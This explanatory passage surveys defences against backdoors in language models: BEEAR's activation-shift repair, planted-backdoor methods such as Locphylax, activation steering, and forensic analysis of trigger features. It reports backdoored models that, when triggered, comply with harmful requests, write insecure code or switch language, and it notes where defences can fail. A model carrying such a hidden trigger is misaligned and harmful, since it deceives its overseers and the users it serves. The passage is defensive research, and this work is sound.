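*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids the token search by using a shift in the model's internal activations as a stand-in for the trigger. The paper reports that very different triggers shifted activations in a fairly uniform direction across prompts. The method looks for such a shift, δ, and adds it to the activations of the last five tokens in the ninth of the model's 32 layers. Activations are continuous, so gradient descent works on them as it does on pixels.

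BEEAR alternates between two steps, much like I-BAU for image classifiers. The first finds the δ that minimises

mean of [loss(unwanted answer | x, δ) − loss(safe answer | x, δ)]

over a set of harmful requests x. The second changes the model's weights θ to minimise

mean loss(safe answer | x, δ) + mean loss(good answer | ordinary prompt)

The first step makes harmful answers likely, and the second trains the model to stay safe despite the shift. In most tests, the unwanted answer was the word "Sure", and the safe answer was the model's usual refusal. The defender used 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary prompts, and didn't need to know whether the model had a backdoor.

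The researchers tested eight models. In seven, the trigger made the model comply with 83% to 99% of harmful requests before the repair and at most 9% afterwards. In the eighth, the trigger produced insecure code on 8 of 17 tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. Scores on a test of helpful conversation rose slightly in most models, although that test is a weak measure of reasoning and other skills.

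Zeng and colleagues also compared BEEAR with a search for actual tokens. When the search used the trigger's length and position, it reduced attack success to 6.6%, close to BEEAR's 5.0%, but took 22.7 hours instead of about six minutes. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt and the search added tokens at the end, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, compared with 8% after BEEAR.

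These results don't establish that δ reproduces the backdoor. Any shift that makes a model comply with harmful requests would satisfy the first step, so the repair may work partly by making refusals more robust in general. The defender also needs to anticipate the kind of harm the attacker intends. For the insecure-code model, the examples of unwanted answers came from a held-out part of the attack dataset, which a real defender wouldn't have. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may fail if the defender prepares for harmful requests while the attacker wants the model to insert a particular web address.

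*Locphylax*, the method in *Backdoor Collapse* (2026), works without the trigger or a matching description of the harm. The defender plants additional backdoors with known triggers, which draws the internal representations of known and unknown backdoors together, and then trains the model to give normal answers. This reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% and kept accuracy within 0.5% of the original model's. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also proposes planting a backdoor to remove unknown ones through shared internal mechanisms.

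Another possible repair is *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion weights. They built one direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions, and no single setting switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. Multiple-choice tests could also miss the damage that steering did to written answers.

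A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. A reconstructed phrase might work in its place, provided it affects the parts of the model that control the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows why this condition matters. In models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.
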